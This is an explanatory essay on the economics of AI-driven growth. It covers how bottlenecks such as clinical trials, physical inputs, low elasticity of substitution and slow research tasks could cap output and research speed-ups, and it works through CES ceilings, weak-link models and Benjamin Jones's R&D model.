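# Bottlenecks that could limit AI-driven growth: physical inputs, clinical trials, experiments, and how limits combine

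## The question and the economics behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up economic growth, the yearly increase in what an economy produces, by taking over work that people now do and by helping to invent new technology. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) contrasts AI researchers and company heads, who expect a large effect within decades or even years, with economists whose papers put output about 4% higher by 2040. Coey traces most of the gap to the economists' belief in bottlenecks. A bottleneck, or weak link, is an input or task that AI does not improve and that limits total output when everything else becomes abundant. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dispute among experts, who differed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would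 progress.

Suppose an AI system proposes a thousand candidate drug molecules in a week. Before doctors can prescribe any of them, someone must make it and test it on cells, then animals, then people, and a regulator must approve it. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives rough times for experiments in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cell cultures and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human experiments often years, or decades if they track long-term outcomes.

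If, hypothetically, finding a drug candidate takes two years and everything afterwards takes eight, cutting the search to a week brings the drug to patients after about eight years instead of ten. Finding more candidates adds little if laboratories can handle only ten at a time. Finding better candidates helps more because fewer fail, so testing with the same laboratories and patients yields more drugs, even though each test takes as long as before.

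### Tasks, cost shares and growth rates

Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for how much output any combination of inputs can produce. The simplest version has two inputs, labour and capital (machines, buildings, tools). Doubling both doubles output, because one could set up a second copy of every workplace. To study automation, economists usually treat output as the result of many tasks. People do each task until a machine can do it more cheaply, and then capital replaces labour in that task.

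The effect of a bottleneck depends on whether inputs are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can replace each other, as a pipetting robot replaces a technician. Complements must be used together, so more of one helps little without the other. A thousand molecules, for example, are of little use without patients to test them on. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the field, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain that when strong complements grow at different speeds, output growth converges to the growth rate of the slowest-growing input, and that input's share of the economy's income approaches 100%. It therefore matters whether the slow input is accumulable, meaning that investment can increase it, as it can chips, power stations and robots, or fixed, like land.

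An input's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it, and it gives a rough idea of how much output could rise if the input became cheaper. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Unlimited free software would raise output, but it would not make food, housing or electricity unlimited. Cost shares can also change over time. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Stanford economist Charles Jones noted that the share of US output paid to computers fell from about 3% to 2% over 25 years, even as computers spread everywhere (Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*). The share fell because computer prices dropped faster than the quantity of computers rose, as one would expect for an input whose complements stay scarce.

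Economists measure technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. If a laboratory runs 1,000 tests a month, and a year later runs 1,020 with the same staff, machines and materials, its TFP has grown by 2%.

Forecasts about AI also need to distinguish a level effect, which raises output once, from a growth effect, which raises the yearly rate of increase. If an income of 100 grows by 2% a year, a one-off gain of 10% lifts it to 110, after which it still grows by 2%. A growth effect might instead leave it at 100 today and raise the rate to 3%. After ten years both incomes are about 134, so the totals alone wouldn't show which effect had occurred. After 35 years the first income is 220 and the second is 281.

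### Research as a kind of production

Lasting growth needs a continuing supply of new ideas. A single new idea can make any number of workers more productive, whereas equipping a million workers with computers, as Jones puts it, takes a million computers. The idea production function relates research inputs to the rate of technical progress. In the version used in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the growth rate equals the number of researchers times their research productivity.

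Bloom and colleagues then measured both research effort and research productivity. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the rise in research effort, because TFP growth itself fell by less than half. These economy-wide totals could mislead if the extra researchers had spread across more kinds of product, each advancing as well as before. So Bloom and colleagues also looked within particular fields, and found research productivity falling by about 5% a year for crop yields, at a similar rate for deaths from cancer and heart disease, and by nearly 7% a year for chips.

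Growth theory uses a number, φ (phi), to describe how existing technology affects the search for more. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) sets the yearly increase in the level of technology, A, equal to research effort times A^φ. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If φ is one half, research effort must double each time technology improves fourfold to keep the growth rate constant. The measurements of Bloom and colleagues fit a φ well below 1.

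Suppose AI takes over a fixed share of research tasks and no more. Human researchers move into the remaining tasks, and progress speeds up for a time. But ideas keep getting harder to find, the automated work soon becomes abundant, and the people doing the remaining tasks again limit the pace of progress. Aghion and colleagues show that if φ is below 1 and tasks are complements, this automation has only a level effect, and long-run growth returns to its old rate.

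### Why full automation changes the result

If AI, with robots where needed, can replace people in every task, including research, many of the models instead predict explosive growth, meaning growth at least about ten times as fast as today's, or growth whose rate keeps rising. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu explained the reasoning in a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). Doubling labour and capital doubles output even with no new ideas. It also doubles the resources for research, and since everyone can use the resulting ideas at once, output more than doubles. For most of history, the supply of people, which biology limits, held back this feedback loop. Investment can increase the supply of AI workers much faster.

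Aghion and colleagues work through two cases. In one, machines make all goods, so output equals the level of technology, A, times capital. The growth rate is then the rate of technical progress, plus the share of output saved times A, minus the rate at which machines lose value. If technology improves by 2% a year, people save 20% of output, A is 0.5 and machines lose 5% of their value a year, the economy grows by 7% a year. Once A has doubled to 1, the economy grows by 17%. The growth rate keeps rising as A does, but it is finite at every date.

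Automating all of research has a stronger effect. In a simple case of their equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to its level. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next takes four, then two, then one, and infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop describing a real economy by then. The model still shows that growth need not settle at a steady rate, but this result requires φ to be above zero. If good ideas run out fast enough, growth slows even when machines do all the research.

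### "Nearly all" against "all"

Aghion and colleagues find that when tasks are complements, explosive growth of this kind requires machines to do every task. Clancy illustrates this with an example in which invention requires many tasks and machines can now do half of them almost instantly. If the people who used to do that half cannot switch to other work, invention goes no faster than before, because the other half takes as long as ever. If they can switch, each remaining task gets twice the staff and takes half the time.

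The same arithmetic goes further. With 90% of tasks automated, the remaining tasks get ten times the staff; with 99%, a hundred times. These are large gains, and at any given level of automation they are finite. At 100% no human task is left to set a limit. The last 1% of tasks therefore separates a hundredfold speed-up from one that human labour does not bound at all. (The sums assume that people retrain without cost and that tasks divide neatly among more hands, which a twelve-month drug trial does not.)

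Automation can also continue steadily for a very long time without accelerating growth. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while every task needs 1% more hours because ideas are harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays constant. Clancy thinks this resembles the twentieth century. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet the economy still grows steadily and labour earns about two thirds of all income by doing the few tasks that remain.

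The requirement that all tasks be automated depends on assuming that tasks are complements. Aghion and colleagues also tried a production function in which inputs replace each other more easily. With half the tasks automated in both goods and research, and φ at one half, growth explodes if a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%.

Besiroglu accepts that bottlenecks exist but disputes how much they matter. He argues that even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks, enough digital workers doing the rest might raise output ten- or a hundredfold. If that happened within a few decades, growth would be explosive while it lasted. High prices for the remaining human tasks would also draw investment into automating them. Clancy replies that this incentive has existed for a century, as wages and research budgets rose, yet growth did not speed up. In 2023, Besiroglu put the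 chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI can do the vast majority of human tasks; Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

Their disagreement is largely about how quickly machines take over human tasks, and the results of later models also depend on this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the opposite case for AI research, in which machines improve rapidly at the tasks they already do but take on new ones too slowly, so the tasks that only people can do eventually determine the pace of progress.

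Even if machines replaced people in every task, some tasks would still be slow. Aghion and colleagues compare computing, whose speed has risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved modestly and is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. If both are essential, power plants set the limit, whether people or machines run them. Robots might run an entire cancer trial, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the tumours came back.

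### What intelligence cannot replace

Amodei assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, and asks what else it would need. He compares this to an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has no spare planes. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps with a given task, and over what period.

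His list of limiting factors, which he calls a guess, has five entries:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace, and many experiments must follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can today.
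- Constraints from humans, such as laws on clinical trials, habits, and the conduct of governments.
- Physical laws, among them the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, though physical laws will not. AI might find laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or help to reform the clinical trial system. He also thinks a larger number of talented researchers could speed up the most important discoveries in biology tenfold or more. One of his reasons is that biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This is good evidence that insight was scarce at that step, but it is not evidence about how long the resulting treatments then spend in trials.

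In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Jones's explanation is that production has weak links. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

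Jones raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without these inventions, in which case computers contributed a great deal even though growth stayed at 2%. No earlier technology replaced people in all tasks, so the past 150 years do not test the case in which the models predict explosive growth. They do show that an enormous improvement in one input need not bring a comparable improvement in the whole economy.

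Three separate questions remain. The first is which inputs bind. For the drug candidates, it could be laboratories, patients, the months spent waiting for results, or the regulator's review. For AI research or manufacturing, it could be something else. The second is how strongly each input binds, since an essential input may cut the gain from AI by a tenth or by nine tenths. The third is what happens when several bind at once. Suppose slow trials alone would take away 40% of the gain from AI, and scarce electricity alone would take away 30%. If the losses add up, 30% of the gain is left. If the remaining shares multiply, 42% is left. If only the tightest limit counts, 60% is left.

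## What makes an input a bottleneck

How strongly an input limits output depends on its cost share and on how easily other inputs can replace it. Economists measure the ease of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting machines, and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker. The σ between machines and workers is then 0.5. If firms kept the same number of machines per worker regardless of price, σ would be 0, and if they used 20% more, σ would be 2. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

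### From averages to minimums

Many models of AI and growth combine inputs with a CES production function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution"), in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. With two inputs, X₁ and X₂, output is

Y = (a·X₁^r + (1 − a)·X₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is the weight of the first input. This formula covers a whole family of averages. With equal weights, a very large σ gives the arithmetic mean of the two inputs, σ = 1 gives the geometric mean, σ = 0.5 gives the harmonic mean, and σ = 0 gives whichever input is smaller. The table shows output when the first input stays at 1 and only the second grows. Output starts at 1 in every row.

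| σ | Kind of average | Second input at 10 | Second input at 100 | Second input unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Arithmetic mean | 5.5 | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.3 | Closer to the minimum | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0 | Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean fits a technician and a robot that do the same job. The harmonic mean fits a person who spends half of each day on one step and half on another. Speeding up one step can at most double that person's output, even if the step becomes instant. The minimum fits car bodies and sets of wheels, because extra wheels don't let a factory build more cars without more bodies.

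Output grows without limit if σ is 1 or above, but approaches a finite limit if σ is below 1, with most of the gain coming early. At σ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in the growing input raises output from 1 to 1.82, and all further increases together add only 0.18.

### Costly inputs, delays and diminishing returns

Even a cheap input can be a bottleneck if nothing else can do its job. A laboratory may spend half its budget on technicians, but they are not a bottleneck if robots can do the same work, because the laboratory can then grow without hiring. Changes in an input's share of spending indicate whether it is a bottleneck. As other inputs become abundant, the scarce input's share rises if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1.

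A delay postpones output without capping it. Suppose each drug trial takes eight years, but a country can run any number of trials at once. Ten times as many good candidates then yield ten times as many drugs, eight years later. If there are only enough patients for fifty trials at a time, the extra candidates have to wait, and the supply of patients is a bottleneck. Delays can also limit the pace of progress when each step needs the result of the one before. Ten year-long experiments that must run in sequence take ten years, no matter how many laboratories are available.

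Diminishing returns differ from bottlenecks. In the geometric case, multiplying one input by ten multiplies output by only 3.2, but each further tenfold increase does the same, so output has no upper limit. Research has its own kind of diminishing returns, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Supplying more of a scarce input removes a bottleneck but does not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

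### How high the ceiling is

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out the largest gain that AI could bring if it made some tasks infinitely productive and left all the rest as they are. Let X₁ stand for the tasks that improve and X₂ for the others. Raising the CES formula to the power r and dividing by Y^r gives

1 = a·(X₁/Y)^r + (1 − a)·(X₂/Y)^r

In competitive markets, firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output. The two terms on the right then equal the cost shares of the two groups, s for the improving tasks and 1 − s for the rest. Now let X₁ grow without limit. Because σ is below 1, r is negative, so X₁^r shrinks to zero and the first term vanishes. Only the second term is left, which made up 1 − s of the original total, so

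(new output / old output)^r = 1 − s

and solving for the ratio gives the ceiling:

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula uses only two numbers, the cost share and σ. Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, which is about 2% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output), and to all cognitive work, which they put at one third of GDP. They get one third by assuming that half of labour's earnings, which are about two thirds of GDP, pays for work a person could do at a computer. The last row of the table applies the formula to tasks that make up 95% of all spending.

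| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all spending | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The more AI can do, the more a forecast depends on σ. For software the choice of σ hardly matters, because even the highest figure is a gain of 6%. For cognitive work, the gain ranges from what a country might make in a decade of ordinary growth to one that would more than triple its income, depending on σ.

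The ceiling matters even for finite productivity gains. If cognitive work becomes ten times as productive and σ is 0.5, output rises to 1.43 times its original level, close to the ceiling of 1.5. An economist who accepts these numbers can therefore expect both very fast AI progress and modest economic growth.

The ceiling assumes that the other inputs stay fixed, so people whose work AI takes over produce nothing afterwards. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, by Matthew Barnett, relaxes this assumption. Barnett used the language model GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it classed 34% of them as possible to do remotely. With σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, automating those tasks would multiply output by about 1.5. If half of the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, 17 of every 100 workers join the 66 already there, and output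 is multiplied by about 1.9. If all of them move, it is multiplied by 2.3. Investment could raise output further where it can increase the supply of the scarce inputs.

All these figures are level effects. A similar ceiling applies inside research, where the consequences for growth are different.

### Stagnant sectors, O-rings and weak links

The idea that slow parts of an economy come to dominate it goes back to the economist William Baumol. In 1967 he divided the economy into progressive sectors, where productivity keeps rising, and stagnant ones such as teaching and live music, where an hour of work yields about as much as it always has. Wages rise in both because, as AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* explains, employers in the stagnant sectors must compete for workers with sectors that can afford to pay more. If factory workers produce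 twice as much and earn twice as much, music teachers' pay must roughly double too. A lesson takes as long as before, so its price doubles relative to factory goods. If people keep buying lessons anyway, more of their spending goes to the sector that does not improve, and average growth slows.

Radiology shows how this can work within a single occupation. Jones recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because they do more than read scans, and automating most of a job can raise the value of the remaining tasks.

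Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product works only if every step goes right, so the steps' chances of success multiply. If each of twenty steps goes right 95% of the time, about 36% of products work. Perfecting one step raises that to about 38%. But if the other nineteen are already perfect, perfecting the last one raises the share from 95% to 100%. Progress on the other steps therefore makes fixing the last one more than twice as valuable. The model has a ceiling because no step can go right more than 100% of the time.

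Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, apply similar reasoning to firms that use AI. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps in one run, and the data scientist checks only the final draft. If AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, the whole run succeeds 73% of the time; at 99% per step, it succeeds 97% of the time. Checking the draft takes the same effort either way. Better AI may therefore change little until longer runs become reliable enough for the firm to reorganise its work around them. Demirer and colleagues also found, in data on business processes and occupations, that the steps AI performs are next to one another far more often than they would be by chance.

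In this model, every step is essential to the firm, as in the minimum case. Under further assumptions, though, many such firms together behave like a CES function, so the economy as a whole can allow some substitution even when production inside each firm is rigid.

In 2011 Charles Jones used weak links to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. A few bad inputs can cancel out the benefits of many good ones. For example, a textile factory with modern machines and skilled workers may still produce little if the power fails every afternoon or lorries cannot reach the port. His 2026 model with Tonetti applies the same logic to one country over time, with tasks in place of inputs such as power and transport.

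### How progress elsewhere creates a bottleneck

An input can become a bottleneck without getting any worse if the other inputs improve faster. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2023) gives the example of cars, which need better energy storage, drivetrains and tyres as well as better software and sensors. If batteries improve slowly while the other parts improve quickly, batteries become the bottleneck and the car as a whole improves slowly.

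The history of batteries also shows how such a limit can be removed. Before the 1970s the best rechargeable batteries used lead and acid, stored little energy for their weight, charged slowly, wore out quickly and gave off explosive hydrogen. Their nickel-based successors made the Toyota Prius possible in 1997, but its battery only assisted a petrol engine. Lithium-ion batteries, invented in 1973 and refined in the 1980s, eventually stored enough energy for mass-produced electric cars, and for drones, which few people had in mind when the work began. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the transistor similarly. Until it began to replace vacuum tubes in the 1950s, the tubes' bulk and fragility held back computers, long-distance telephones and audio amplifiers.

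The harmonic mean of two inputs illustrates this numerically. When the inputs are equal, each accounts for half of all spending, and doubling one of them raises output by a third. Once one input has grown tenfold, the one that hasn't grown limits output more tightly. It accounts for 91% of spending, and doubling it raises output by 83%, more than twice the earlier gain.

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish this mechanism from slow adjustment, such as the decades factories took to reorganise around electric motors. Firms may already know how to use a new technology and still have to wait for a missing part. In US data, Acemoglu and colleagues found that productivity grew more slowly in industries whose suppliers had advanced unevenly.

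Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. Ever better machines would have become so abundant relative to human work that capital's share of income would have fallen to nearly zero, instead of the actual 42%. Further improvements would then have been worth almost nothing. On this account, past growth came more from moving machines onto tasks where people had been the limit than from improving machines at the tasks they already did.

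The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It uses σ = 0.3, and with σ = 0.1 it falls to 57%. Jones and Tonetti also used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to estimate which tasks machines had taken over by each decade. Their main calculation implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in private business. If automation went half as fast as the tool estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

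### Estimates of σ

Everything above depends on σ being below 1. Most of the direct evidence concerns capital and labour. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. The average, giving each study equal weight, is 0.9, which would mean a very high ceiling or none. About three quarters of the estimates lie between 0 and 1, and 21% are above 1.

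Gechert and colleagues argue that this average is too high because researchers publish selectively. A negative σ makes no sense, so a researcher who finds one will probably discard it. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible and gets published. If so, imprecise studies should report larger values than precise ones, and they do. Extrapolating to a perfectly precise study gives an average of 0.5, and several other correction methods give values between about 0.4 and 0.55.

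The figure falls again, to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60, when Gechert and colleagues give more weight to the methods they consider best. Their two most important choices are to favor comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, which differ in too many other ways, and to favor studies that use information on the cost of capital as well as on wages. Other economists may disagree about which methods are best, but comparisons between countries would give 0.5, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.81, which is also below 1.

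*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimates σ using data from individual US factories. When wages rise, a factory can use more machines per worker, and production can also shift towards factories that already rely on machines. Together, these effects give a σ between 0.5 and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

Published estimates of σ measure substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it cannot. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower. When wages rise, firms shift some tasks to machines, which makes the measured σ between capital and labour higher than it would be if the division of tasks were fixed. They therefore treat the published estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks and choose 0.3. The argument holds within their model, but it does not establish that AI will divide up work the way past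 machines did.

Epoch AI draws on different studies and reaches the opposite conclusion. Barnett cites a review of 682 estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled workers. Most lie between 1 and 3, though correcting for publication bias may put the true value nearer 4. Because remote work tends to require education, Barnett uses these estimates as a guide to how well it can replace other work. If σ is 10 and remote labour becomes a hundred to a thousand times as abundant, output grows more than tenfold.

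Both bodies of evidence can be right, because machines and workers may be complements even though graduates and non-graduates are substitutes. Much then depends on whether AI is more like another machine or another educated worker. Coey suggests adding "digital labour" to the Jones and Tonetti model as a separate input that investment can expand. Digital labour could directly relieve the shortage of human workers, but only in tasks it can perform. A graduate can leave a desk job to work in a hospital or on a building site, but software would need a capable robot to do the same.

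### Large changes, long periods and new products

Barnett's other evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers moved to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people leaving work altogether. Fitting a CES function to the data gave a σ of about 13, which Barnett warns readers not to take literally. A reply, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, points out that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to remote work, so the episode is weak evidence about other tasks. Government support also propped up output.

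The reply's main objection is that σ may change when an input grows a thousandfold. It replaces Barnett's single production function with two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Customers can easily buy more from one and less from the other, but neither firm can readily swap remote for in-person work. As remote work becomes abundant, in-person work makes up a growing share of both firms' costs, and σ for the whole economy drops from about 10 to below 1. In one version, output stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level. In another, with almost the same starting σ, it rises fiftyfold because customers switch almost entirely to accounting. A constant σ of 10 would give about 300 times. The three models start with nearly the same σ, but their predictions for a very large increase in remote work differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

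A few very large historical changes offer evidence about σ. The share of income that goes to computers has fallen, as one would expect if σ is below 1. Farming's share has also fallen, to 1% to 2% of US output. By contrast, Epoch AI notes that British textiles took a larger share of the economy during the Industrial Revolution as machines made them cheap. But British mills sold to much of the world, so their growth partly reflects foreign demand rather than easy substitution at home.

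Gechert and colleagues' figure of 0.3 for σ is a long-run estimate, so it already accounts for a common objection to low values, that firms need time to replace their equipment. They find that explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones. They also find a slight upward trend, at which σ would take about 175 years to reach 1. However, "long run" in these studies means long enough for firms to adjust to new prices, which is much less time than it takes to invent a new kind of battery.

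Coey argues that the weak-links model leaves out this kind of invention. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottleneck, where the gain is largest. Coey adds that better tools may help people with the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti assume that a task goes either to a machine or to a person, so in their model a nurse with an AI assistant is no better at nursing than one without. Both points weaken the assumption that everything outside the automated group stays as it is, though how much depends on the bottleneck. Chemists were able to improve batteries over decades, but research can shorten a five-year follow-up of patients only if someone finds an earlier measurement that predicts the result.

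New products can also avoid old tasks. Nobody has to sort an email or carry it to a door, so the speed of the postal service stopped mattering for most messages. Jones and Tonetti reply that when tasks are complements, adding a new essential task adds another weak link and can even lower output. They prefer to treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version of their model in which new goods bring new tasks, and it gave many of the same predictions.

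This description fits email reasonably well, as a new way of delivering a message, but it fits a vaccine less well. Smallpox vaccination eventually removed the need to nurse smallpox patients at all, so nurses could care for other people. An invention like this frees the scarce input itself, so the gain can exceed a ceiling calculated from the old cost shares.

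## How bottlenecks limit research

A bottleneck in a factory limits how much the factory makes. Research produces new technology, so a bottleneck there limits how fast technology improves. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much AI could speed up research if part of the work stayed as slow as before. (Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University, is a different economist from Charles Jones, though both are among the three authors of Aghion and colleagues.)

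### A laboratory with a fixed budget

The model describes a research group that spends a fixed budget on improving one thing, which could be as narrow as solar cell efficiency or as broad as human longevity. The work consists of many tasks that people can do, some of which machines can do too. Machines here include AI, microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. The group uses a machine for a task if that gets more of the task done per dollar than paying researchers would. It then divides its budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

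If Z is the thing the group wants to improve, then

yearly increase in Z = ζ · Z^φ · R

where R combines the output of all the tasks in a CES function, ζ (zeta) is a constant, and φ again describes how past progress affects further progress. AI can raise R by taking over more tasks or by getting better at the tasks it already does. How far R rises also depends on the strength of bottlenecks, which Benjamin Jones writes as θ (theta). It equals (σ − 1)/σ, and his main case, θ = −1, is σ = 0.5, the harmonic mean.

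Statistics from the US and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put labour at about two thirds of research spending, leaving one third for everything else. If AI only makes machines better at what they already do, a 1% improvement in all machines therefore speeds up progress by about a third of 1%, and further improvements add less and less. At σ = 0.5, progress is 1.7 times as fast with machines ten times better, 2.0 times as fast with machines a hundred times better, and 2.25 times as fast with infinitely good machines.

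Even this ceiling assumes that AI improves everything a laboratory pays for apart from labour. Much of that third goes on buildings, materials and instruments, and better AI does not enlarge a telescope's mirror, for example. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, the ceiling falls to 1.44, even if AI becomes infinitely good at them.

### Where the freed money goes

With the same σ and the same one-third share of spending, the Jones and Tonetti formula gives a ceiling of 1.5, compared with 2.25 in Benjamin Jones's model. The ceiling is lower because the formula holds the inputs to all other tasks fixed, while in Benjamin Jones's model the laboratory moves the money it saves to the tasks that still limit its progress.

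Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on researchers. If the machine tasks became infinitely productive, progress would be 1.5 times as fast with the same number of researchers, as in Jones and Tonetti's formula. But the machine tasks would also cost almost nothing, so the laboratory could spend the whole $3 million on researchers and hire 50% more of them. Because the researchers' tasks would be the only remaining limit, progress would speed up by another factor of 1.5, making it 2.25 times as fast in total.

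For any cost share s, the ceiling with unchanged inputs is

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Moving the money multiplies the inputs to the remaining tasks by 1/(1 − s), and output rises by the same factor. Because σ/(1 − σ) + 1 equals 1/(1 − σ), the new ceiling is

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, the two exponents are 1 and 2. Barnett's estimate that automating remote work could multiply output by 2.3 also uses the second exponent, but in his case displaced workers, rather than money, move to the remaining tasks.

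The larger figure is possible only if there are more researchers to hire. Benjamin Jones takes wages and machine prices as given because research is only about 3% of the economy. This assumption is reasonable for one laboratory or one field. But if every field tried to hire 50% more researchers, wages would rise, and many of the recruits would need years of training. With a fixed number of researchers, the gain in the example stays at 1.5.

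### Automating researchers' own tasks

Benjamin Jones's San Francisco Fed talk, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), gives a reason to expect AI to be good at choosing what to try. Researchers' papers and patents have less impact the further they stray from their previous work, and this penalty has grown since the 1970s. An AI model trained on the literature of every field is not confined to one specialism. GNoME, a materials tool from Google DeepMind, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as chemists already knew. But these proposals, like the thousand drug molecules, come near the start of a project.

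AI can therefore do more for research by taking over further tasks than by perfecting one of them. The same formula gives the ceiling, but s now covers every task that becomes infinitely productive. Suppose AI perfects all the non-labour tasks and also takes over a quarter of what researchers do. The remaining tasks account for half of the original spending (three quarters of two thirds), so the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 2 squared, or 4. The table shows the ceiling for other cases and values of σ.

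| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Remaining tasks' share of original spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.3 times | 1.44 times | 2.1 times |
| All non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 5.1 times |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2.7 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| The same, plus 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 4.8 times | 9 times | 81 times |
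| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 48 times | 225 times | 51,000 times |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, because growth rose by a factor of 10 to 20 with the Industrial Revolution. At σ = 0.5, AI can't reach that threshold, however capable it is, unless it takes over about half of researchers' tasks. If it takes over only slightly more than that, it has to be almost infinitely productive at them. Suppose machines already do half of all research tasks. If AI then takes over 60% of researchers' tasks, machines need to become about a hundred times more productive. If it takes over 80%, about ten times is enough. The minimum share of researchers' tasks that AI must take over is 70% at σ = 0.3 and 16% at σ = 0.75.

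Under this model, biology could speed up tenfold, as Amodei hopes, only if AI, with or without robots, can do more than about half of what biologists do. If most of their tasks require physical laboratory work that robots can't do, millions of AI geniuses in a data centre will not produce that speed-up.

The ceiling of 225 also assumes that AI makes every instrument and building infinitely productive. If half of the non-labour tasks instead stay as they are, the same formula implies that automating 90% of human tasks speeds up progress at most 18 times, and automating all of them at most 36 times. A tenfold speed-up then requires automating 78% of human tasks, up from about half. Equipment that takes up a sixth of the budget matters little while people are the main limit, but it becomes the main limit once AI has replaced most of them. Benjamin Jones therefore expects much larger gains in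 pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

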